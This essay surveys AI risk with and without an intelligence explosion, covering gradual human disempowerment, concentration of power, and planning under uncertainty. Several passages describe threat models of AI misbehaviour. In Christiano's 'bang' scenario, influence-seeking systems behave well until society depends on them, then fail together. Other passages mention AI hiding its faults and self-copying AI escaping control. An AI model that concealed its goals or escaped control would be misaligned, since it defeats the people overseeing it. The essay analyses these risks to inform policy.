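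- A system could understand human values perfectly without adopting them.
- A system with internet access could copy itself onto thousands of computers, and researchers would be tempted to skip inconvenient precautions against this.

Language models have since learned much common sense from text, so the fourth reason is weaker than it was in 2015. The others have held up well, and the Hugging Face case lends some support to the last. None of the six reasons requires AI to improve itself.

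Krakovna also answers people who think slow progress would leave humans in control. She doubts that governments and universities could keep up with AI that reached or passed the human level "over months or even years". This is a good answer to someone who expects a two-year takeoff, but it isn't enough if the takeoff lasts forty years. Her argument then has to rely on competition between companies and countries, which could keep them from using the extra time well.

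Misuse by people could get worse without an explosion, because AI gets cheaper. If the cost of running an AI with a given ability falls fourfold a year, an attack that needs $1 million of computing today will need about $1,000 of it in five years. Chan and colleagues note that the spread of AI could help preserve checks on power. But wider access would also help more people carry out attacks, so measures against either misuse or concentrated power may worsen the other.

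Companies could also gain enormous power by ordinary economic means. Suppose that a few AI companies receive 1% of a country's income, and that their income grows by 30% a year while the country's total income grows by 5%. After about 18 years, they would receive half of the country's income. No single year would look like a seizure of power, and the companies could spend more on lobbying each year. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects employees, suppliers and others who depend on AI companies to form a political bloc that defends the companies.

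### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI system plots against anyone. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people for two reasons. First, people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Second, all three need human work and thought, which limits how badly they can treat people. This need is easy to overlook because it has never gone away.

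In the economy, the process might run as follows:

1. Workers currently receive about 60% of American output as pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Businesses produce what people want mainly because people earn money by working.
2. Companies that hand more decisions to AI act faster and at lower cost, so they take business from companies that don't.
3. Students and employers stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to learn, which makes people less competitive even before AI can do the work.
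4. Pay falls as a share of income. Unless governments redistribute far more than they ever have, consumers' share of spending falls too.
5. AI systems make more and more of the decisions about what to buy and where to invest, and production follows those decisions instead of what people want.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "relative" disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from "absolute" disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first can lead to the second. If output rises 100-fold while the share that people control falls to 2%, people can buy twice as much as before on average, so they may feel that things are going well. But they are competing for a fixed amount of land against buyers with 49 times as much to spend. Housing and food could become unaffordable even if entertainment were almost free.

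This process requires AI to replace nearly all human work, because people who still do the "weak links" keep their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues give an example in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so high wages would be poor evidence that people would keep their influence.

Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas, customs and stories have always needed people to spread them, so those that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. AI can create and spread culture without that limit. An early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their accounts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because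 AI systems could reproduce it easily. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, though critical of such arguments, accepts that the need to keep people alive and productive has limited how culture evolves, and that this limit would disappear if AI made human labour obsolete.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that this need helped make governments more responsive, and note that oil states, which depend less on taxing their citizens, can ignore them more easily. If taxes came mainly from AI companies, and AI ran the police, the army and the offices, governments would have less reason to fear strikes, mutinies or protests. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant.

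Using one of these systems to repair another could simply move the problem. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state for their living just as the state was ceasing to depend on them.

Each AI system in this account could do exactly what its operator asked, so better control of individual systems would not be enough to prevent the danger.

### A whimper or a bang

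Christiano describes a related failure that does depend on AI systems not doing what people really want. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as fewer reported crimes, but badly for the goals behind them, such as less crime. AI would widen this gap by making trial and error much more powerful. Police forces could improve their figures by suppressing complaints, and advisers could convince investors that their money was doing good when it wasn't.

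People would notice some of this and correct the measures, but the corrections would eventually become too complicated for people to design without AI. Countries that held back would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano calls this going out "with a whimper", because there might never be a moment when most people agreed that things had gone wrong.

In Christiano's other ending, "with a bang", training might produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They would score well because being useful is a good way to gain influence. They would behave well until society depended so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. A war, disaster or cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures. Christiano also imagines a quieter version in which generals give an order and nothing happens.

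A sudden collapse (the "bang") is more speculative than a gradual decline (the "whimper"). AI systems with a lot of influence would also have a lot to lose in a collapse, so they might try to prevent one. A gradual decline requires only institutions that pursue the wrong metrics, and these already exist.

Christiano now worries about a much faster scenario. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. He wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

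### Could voters and owners reverse course?

One objection is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments. Retired people live well without working because the law protects their savings. Everyone could likewise live on shares in an AI economy or on taxes from it, and a large majority that disliked the results could change the law.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that legal ownership may mean little. Kings once owned everything and held absolute power, at least on paper, yet became figureheads. He imagines a small group of people who legally own an economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's but don't produce anything or make its decisions. He doubts their property would be safe, but says the outcome is uncertain because keeping people alive would cost very little.

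His comparison to monarchs supports relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment, because many monarchs kept their palaces after losing their power. But they lost it to other people, whose laws and customs still protected them, and nobody knows whether such customs would survive in an economy run by AI.

Jedlička objects that people would fight back. He says accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse, and portray the public as onlookers. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on AI. The next workers to lose their jobs may be highly skilled and good at organising. He also expects countries to differ. The European Union, for example, has stronger protections for workers, and China keeps tighter control over how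 companies deploy AI, so disempowerment might not be as "global and permanent" as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

They reply that AI could help governments predict and suppress unrest, and that countries which gave up the economic benefits of AI would fall behind those that didn't. The second reply is stronger when countries differ only slightly in how much control citizens have over their government. If one country's citizens had visibly lost that control, other countries might accept slower growth to avoid the same fate.

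Jedlička is right that the slide would probably meet serious opposition. But strikes work because employers need the strikers, and AI would remove that leverage. Screenwriters could bargain while studios still needed people to write scripts. Resistance therefore has a good chance early on and a much worse one later, so people's ability to reverse course depends largely on trying while others still need their work.

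### Is an explosion the wrong thing to argue about?

Smith says that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near, and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. He increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion. Krakovna made a similar complaint in 2015, when sceptics dismissed every worry about AI because an explosion sounded like science fiction.

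One way to test Smith's view is to ask which dangers people could stop worrying about if somebody proved an explosion impossible.

| Danger | If an explosion happens | If an explosion is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| One company, state or AI system suddenly gains a decisive lead | A lead of months could be enough | Much less likely |
| A catastrophic failure comes without smaller ones first | Likely, because there is little time between generations | Less likely, unless systems hide their faults |
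| People use AI for attacks | New weapons may arrive before defences | Defenders have longer to prepare, but more people can afford an attack |
| Capable AI pursues the wrong goals | Almost no time to find and fix the problem | More time, but the same problem |
| AI companies accumulate power through markets | May matter less than a sudden lead | Can build up for decades |
| People gradually lose influence | Could happen within a few years | Remains possible, and may be harder to notice |

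The proof would remove most of the first danger and reduce the next three. It would do little about the last two, which might make up a larger share of the remaining risk. So Smith's doubts are justified if the question is whether AI is dangerous at all. People who reject the idea of an explosion still need to answer Krakovna and Kulveit and colleagues.

The explosion matters much more to the question of how soon people must act, because they would have to prepare for one in advance.

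Belief in an explosion would also create some danger, whether or not one was possible. Chan and colleagues warn that a country might threaten or attack a rival to stop it from gaining a decisive lead. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect a technological one. A government that bombed data centres to prevent an explosion would do the same damage even if none was coming.

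Most of the reasons for concern about AI would still hold without an explosion, but much of the urgency would go away. Gradual disempowerment would still be urgent, because people would have to protect their influence before AI could replace most of their work, which could happen within decades even if AI progress never accelerated.

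## How should long-run plans allow for a transformation without an explosion?

Nobody knows whether AI will bring an intelligence explosion or a slower transformation, so a long-run plan has to work reasonably well in both cases. People who expect an explosion fear many of the same things as people who expect a slower transformation, but the two groups would spend the next ten years differently. For example, pension reform can wait if an explosion may begin in 2028, but it may matter more than anything a single laboratory does if AI is going to transform the economy over forty years.

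### Planning for an explosion

The simplest plan is for people to prepare before the explosion starts, because they won't have time afterwards, and to concentrate on the handful of companies that could start one. They leave later problems, from curing diseases to governing space, to an aligned superintelligence. On this view, alignment is almost the only thing worth working on now, because people would lose control of the future without it, making their other plans useless, and an aligned superintelligence could solve the other problems better than they could.

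William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call this the "all or nothing" view in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and they reject it. They expect AI to bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and they illustrate this by compressing the century after 1925 into a decade. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People would still think at their usual speed, so it would be like living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

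MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people can put off some work. There is little point in paying more chemists to search for drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better. But they think other work can't wait:

- Some problems will arrive before superintelligence does. A small group could use less advanced AI to seize control of a country, and any later superintelligence would then work for that group.
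- Some opportunities will disappear. Countries are already setting precedents on autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on space by about 2027. The last one stayed almost unchanged for nearly sixty years.
- Treaties take years to negotiate. Politicians and chief executives also hold office for years, so the people in charge when an explosion starts may still be in charge when it ends.
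- Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them had won, it would have no reason to share.

The last argument is the most original but the hardest to act on, because a promise to share is worthless unless the winner has to keep it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such promises would be very difficult to make credible. Their other suggestions are more practical. Governments could change their purchasing rules so that officials in sensitive jobs can use the best models. Companies could decide in advance what an AI should do if a president's order seems to conflict with the constitution. Machine learning researchers could form a union and refuse to work for anyone who crosses certain lines, though this would work only while companies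 still need them.

Chan and colleagues concentrate on what governments should do, and set three priorities:

- **Find out what is happening inside the companies.** Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast it is progressing, and how they divide their budgets among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Auditors could also work inside the companies, as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants.
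- **Develop ways to steer and slow an explosion.** These include limits on how much AI's abilities may grow in a given period, ways to pause particular research jobs in a data centre, and tools to check that other countries are keeping an agreement.
- **Prepare society.** Governments would write emergency plans, pay for medical defences against engineered viruses, and give courts, legislatures and citizens AI tools to check how officials use AI.

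Governments would prepare these measures in advance and activate many of them only when the evidence justified it, which makes them better suited to an uncertain future than permanent restrictions. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a government could use badly written rules to slow every company except its favourite.

### What changes if the transformation takes decades

Most of the plan for an explosion assumes that time is short, so parts of it change completely if the transformation takes forty years. The advice on drugs is one such part, because people can't leave problems to a superintelligence that is decades away. If AI that can replace human drug researchers is thirty years away, patients will depend until then on the drugs that people find with weaker tools.

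Without an explosion, individual leaders would matter less and the rules for choosing them would matter more. An explosion might happen within one American president's term, and that president's judgement could be decisive. A forty-year transformation would include ten presidential elections, so good ways to check and remove leaders would help more than trying to have the right person in office at the right moment.

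Institutions could also learn. A government could try a new kind of unemployment insurance in one region, compare the results with those in another region, and change the scheme if it failed. But institutions may not use the time they have to learn, as sixty years of almost unchanged space law suggest. A long-run plan should therefore include occasions to revise it, such as laws that expire unless the legislature renews them.

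Without an explosion, many more people would make the important decisions. A few companies build the leading models, but hospitals, banks, schools, courts and trade unions decide how to use them. *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, by Magnus Vinding, points out that people who try to influence the one system they expect to become powerful may pick the wrong one. Laws and shared values can influence many systems at once.

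People should make some of those decisions themselves, however good AI becomes at giving advice. These include who should own the AI companies, how people without jobs should get an income, and which public offices only humans should hold. An AI could predict the results of each option, but the choice also depends on what people value and whether they will accept the outcome as legitimate. In a slow transformation, a society that postpones these decisions is in effect choosing each year to keep its existing rules.

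Suppose a country funds its pensions by taxing wages, and wages fall from 60% to 40% of national output. If tax rates stay the same, this revenue falls by a third relative to output, while more people need support. Someone who starts work in 2027 may retire in the 2070s, so the country has to design the system long before anyone knows how far AI will advance. It also has to act while workers still have the bargaining power to insist on a fair share, because AI could gradually disempower them.

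Even people who expect an intelligence explosion need a plan for a transformation without one if they hope to prevent it. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, publishes all AI research and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. If that worked, the world would have powerful AI without superintelligence for well over a decade, and governments would need policies on work and ownership for that whole period.

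### Resilience, open options or patience

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means making society better at absorbing harm and recovering from it. They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a main goal of policy. They propose measures that protect democratic institutions, measures that build the technical and policy skills that defences require, and measures that help whatever path AI takes. A fourth kind makes sense only if AI stays under human control, so it alone depends on their being right about the future.

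*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) compares resilience with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If thieves copied a restricted model, the restrictions on it would be useless, but resilience measures such as vaccine factories and secure hospital computers would still help.

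Stephen Downes quotes three further objections to extraordinary measures of this kind. Such measures restrict people because of harms that haven't happened yet, restrict people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal processes of government. The first objection is a good one if AI changes slowly, because evidence of harm will probably arrive in time to act on it. It is much weaker if an explosion is possible, because the first clear evidence might come too late.

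Resilience is difficult mainly because so many people have to act and pay for it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and say that governments find it easier to justify rules for AI companies than to improve policymaking across society. They warn that governments that put off investing in resilience may have to resort to harsher, less effective measures later. That argument should appeal even to people who expect an explosion, because defences take years to build and would have to be in place before the explosion began.

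RAND, an American policy research organisation, proposes that the United States spend money now to keep its choices open. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises this "Freedom of Action" strategy. It involves investing in AI safety, monitoring AI development at home and abroad, reforming the national security agencies, and helping citizens and firms prepare for crises. The country could then choose among seven broader strategies as it learned more. They range from racing ahead to developing superintelligence jointly with China, halting AI development worldwide or, if all else fails, building protected settlements where some people could survive. The choice depends on five uncertainties:

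| Uncertainty | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to being so dangerous that its risks outweigh its benefits? | Buy time and build defences | The case for faster development gets stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Building and deploying advanced AI makes more sense | Restrain development or protect people in other ways |
| Can countries cooperate to restrain AI? | Negotiate limits | Only coercion could enforce limits |
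| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | The United States might act alone, if it expects to stay ahead | Nobody can dictate terms to the world |
| Can controls on technology suppress AI programmes? | Deterrence becomes possible | Some countries can press ahead while others hold back |

An intelligence explosion would bring dangerous AI closer and make a decisive lead more likely, so it would affect at least two of the answers even though it isn't on the list. Clark, who works at Anthropic, thinks current American policy resembles the strategy of racing ahead. He compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on brakes or seatbelts.

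RAND's advice is a better guide to preparation than to commitments, because some options rule out others. Every year of unrestricted development makes a worldwide halt harder to arrange. A bargain between the United States and China to share power would work only if each gave up the option of keeping all of it, so a country that always insisted on its freedom of action could never make one.

Two other RAND papers give related advice. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever route AI takes, instead of trying to win a race or slow one down. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compares competition in AI to a marathon in which countries accumulate the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption,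 so careful countries would have an advantage. Jackson's argument is persuasive for a contest that lasts thirty years, but in an explosion a country that stopped to repair its mistakes might never catch up.

Because Thorstad doubts that an explosion will happen, he favors more patience. Safety research on today's models may be irrelevant to AI built in a completely different way, just as safety methods for the rule-based programs of earlier decades are of little use for neural networks. Later generations will know more, have more money and, if all goes well, have fewer urgent problems such as extreme poverty. He also thinks that "windfall clauses", which would bind AI companies to share profits above a very high level, remain important but become less urgent.

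His argument is strong for technical work that depends on one kind of model, but weaker for institutions. A windfall clause is easier to agree on before any company has a windfall, because nobody yet knows who will have to pay. Later generations may also be richer but have little power to change the system they inherit.

Vinding shares Thorstad's doubts but doesn't recommend waiting. He argues that a society can lock in its values during slow growth too, and that in a slow transformation people may have a better chance of success and do less accidental harm. He recommends building up funds and a larger movement to use when people know more, and improving values and institutions in the meantime. His advice is partly for longtermists, who give great weight to how their actions affect the distant future.

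In *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, Vinding gives another reason to focus on values rather than technology. If computing power keeps growing at current rates, it could reach its physical limits in about 250 years. Almost any society would want technology that good, so pushing for it now may make little difference in the long run. Values and institutions could develop in many more ways than technology could. Vinding presents this as speculation, and one weakness is that institutions people improve today may not survive for 250 years.

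### A choice between two programmes

Suppose a foundation can afford only one of two programmes, one to prepare for an explosion and one to prepare for a slow transformation. The values below are invented, and measure how much good each programme would do:

| Programme | If an explosion happens | If the transformation is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare for an explosion | 3 | 0 |
| Prepare for a slow transformation | 0.5 | 2 |

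If p is the probability of an explosion, the explosion programme has an expected value of 3p, and the slow programme has an expected value of 0.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − 1.5p. These are equal when 4.5p = 2, so the explosion programme is better only if p is above about 44%. The threshold is below 50% because choosing the wrong programme loses 2.5 in value if an explosion happens and only 2 if it doesn't.

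Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can estimate p. Insurers can use records of past accidents, but there are no records of past intelligence explosions. The calculation partly avoids this problem, because the foundation only has to decide whether p is above or below 44%. Even that is too much to ask if its advisers' estimates range from 20% to 60%. The dividing line also moves a long way when the invented values change:

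| Change to the values | The explosion programme is better if p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Early work does twice as much good in an explosion (3 becomes 6) | 27% |
| Half the work for an explosion isn't ready in time (3 becomes 1.5) | 67% |
| Other people would later do half the work for a slow transformation anyway (2 becomes 1) | 29% |
| Work for a slow transformation is more likely to succeed and last (2 becomes 3) | 55% |

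A shortage of time before an explosion is a stronger reason to favour quick projects than to favour work on an explosion in general. People often argue that early work counts for more if an explosion is coming, because only those who start now will have time to help, and the second row of the table supports this. But the shortage of time also makes them less likely to finish, as the third row shows. A five-year research project would be useless in an explosion that started in two years, whereas a draft emergency law might be ready.

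The extra time in a slow transformation also has mixed effects. Thorstad argues that later generations will be better placed to act, which lowers the value of starting now, while Vinding argues that success is more likely, which raises it. Which effect is larger depends on the type of work. Later researchers can still do a study that nobody does today, but political influence is hard to recover once people have lost it.

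A slow transformation also makes mistakes easier to correct. If the foundation prepares for an explosion and none comes, it can change course after five years. If that let it recover half the good it had missed, the explosion programme would be worth 1 instead of 0 in a slow transformation, and the dividing line would again fall to 29%. An explosion might not allow such a correction. This difference is probably the best reason to prepare for an explosion that is less likely than not, though it doesn't justify ignoring the possibility of a slow one.

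The foundation might also find a third programme that did 1.5 units of good in either future. This programme would have the highest expected value if p were between 33% and 50%, although someone who knew which future was coming would do better with one of the other two. General measures are therefore most attractive to people who are very unsure.

### Measures for both futures, and measures that conflict

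People can agree on what to do about AI without agreeing on a forecast. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains why it is hard to find a middle ground between Narayanan and Kapoor's view and the "AI 2027" scenario, in which AI research automates itself and progress accelerates rapidly. Yet two months later, people from both sides wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) together. Kapoor and his co-authors want companies to be transparent, independent auditors to check them, and governments to get better at tracking AI. They also want to let AI's economic benefits spread while preventing it from controlling critical systems on its own or improving itself without monitoring.

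Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, use the term "no-regret steps" for the foundations of a national strategy. Several measures seem to deserve that description:

- Independent audits could reveal an explosion early. In a slow transformation they would help hospitals and banks judge which systems to trust.
- Vaccine factories and better disease monitoring would help against an engineered virus in either future, and against natural ones.
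- Training for officials would help governments keep up with an explosion, and would also help them run ordinary services.
- Legal limits on government use of AI could prevent both a sudden seizure of power and a gradual loss of rights.
- Tools for verifying agreements would be useful whenever countries decided to slow down. They take years to develop, so waiting until someone needs them would be a mistake.

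None of these is free, and a measure that helps in both futures may still be a poor use of money. The harder decisions concern measures that could help in one future and do harm in the other:

| Measure | If an explosion is possible soon | If change takes decades |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the training of more capable AI | Buys time to make AI safe | Delays medicines and growth, perhaps for little gain in safety |
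| Allow only a few companies to have powerful models | Leaves fewer places to monitor | Could give those companies power for decades |
| Publish all AI research | Could help more laboratories start an explosion | Spreads power and lets outsiders check for faults |
| Speed up software research now | Could make a later explosion slower and more manageable | Uses up time that people could have spent preparing |
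| Wait for better evidence | May leave no time to act | Lets people make better-informed decisions |

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose speeding up software research. If people made more of the easy improvements now, automated researchers would have fewer left to find, so an explosion would start earlier but reach a lower peak speed. This is a risky way to seek safety, because it could start an explosion before anyone was ready. It also makes no sense if an explosion would never have happened.

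Whether a halt is worth campaigning for also depends on what its supporters could do instead. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding points out that even someone who thinks a pause would be good and achievable might do more good with other work, such as preventing the very worst outcomes.

Conditional rules avoid some of these conflicts. Suppose a law barred companies from making more AI progress in one year than they would make in three years at the 2026 pace. In a slow transformation, companies would never reach the limit, so the law would add little burden beyond the work of measuring progress. In an explosion, the law would already be in force. But it would work only if regulators could measure progress reliably and other countries had similar limits. Regulators could more easily test a narrower rule, such as a minimum wait before a company uses a new model for research.

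### When to change the plan

Better evidence could be worth a lot to the foundation with two programmes. At a probability of 44%, either programme has an expected value of about 1.3. If the foundation could find out which future was coming before it chose a programme, the expected value would be about 2.4. Even if waiting for the evidence halved the value of preparing for an explosion, the expected value would still be about 1.8. But if the evidence came so late that preparing for an explosion was useless, the foundation would gain nothing by waiting.

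Four measurements would be especially useful:

| Measurement | Evidence for an explosion | Evidence for a slower transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort (r), with the supply of chips fixed | Clearly above 1 in repeated trials | Clearly below 1 in repeated trials |
| Generation time, from one AI system to its successor | Gets shorter while each generation brings as large a gain as before | Stays the same, or gets shorter only because companies release smaller improvements |
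| Share of research done by AI | Rises while progress accelerates | Rises while the pace hardly changes |
| Pace of AI progress | Keeps rising without faster growth in staff or chips | Levels off while AI does more of the research |

No single number is enough to plan on. A company that halves the time between generations but also halves the gain from each one is progressing no faster. Estimates of r have also been too uncertain to act on alone, though the reports on research budgets that Chan and colleagues propose would help narrow them.

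MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance that an explosion has begun once AI has automated, for example, 50% of machine learning researchers' labour. An agreed trigger would help because each step may seem too small to justify a response. But 50% is better as an early warning than as a definition, because even if AI did its half of the work instantly, the pace would only double, and AI would have to do two thirds of the work to triple it.

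The gap between a warning and an emergency could be short. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. At that steady rate, a share would rise from half to two thirds in just over three months. This is a rough guide at best, because the last tasks may be much harder to automate. Still, a law that takes two years to pass would have to be in place before the warning came, with the trigger written into it.

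A trigger would also give companies a reason to report a low figure. They could count a project as human work because a manager approved the final result. Auditors would therefore need access to the underlying records. Before any company came close to the limit, the law would also need to define what counts as research done by AI.

Planners also need to know when to stop preparing for an explosion. Suppose that for two years AI did most of the research at several laboratories, the pace of progress stayed level, and estimates of r from large trials were below 1. The foundation would then have good reason to move most of its money to work on jobs, ownership and law. It should still pay for some monitoring, because better chips or robot-built factories could start an explosion later.

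Governments should require less evidence to begin cheap, reversible preparations than to abandon them. They can cancel an emergency exercise or let an unused law expire, but they may not have time to run the exercise or pass the law once an explosion has begun. This doesn't apply to bombing a rival's data centres or giving one company a permanent monopoly, because those would do lasting damage if the alarm turned out to be false.
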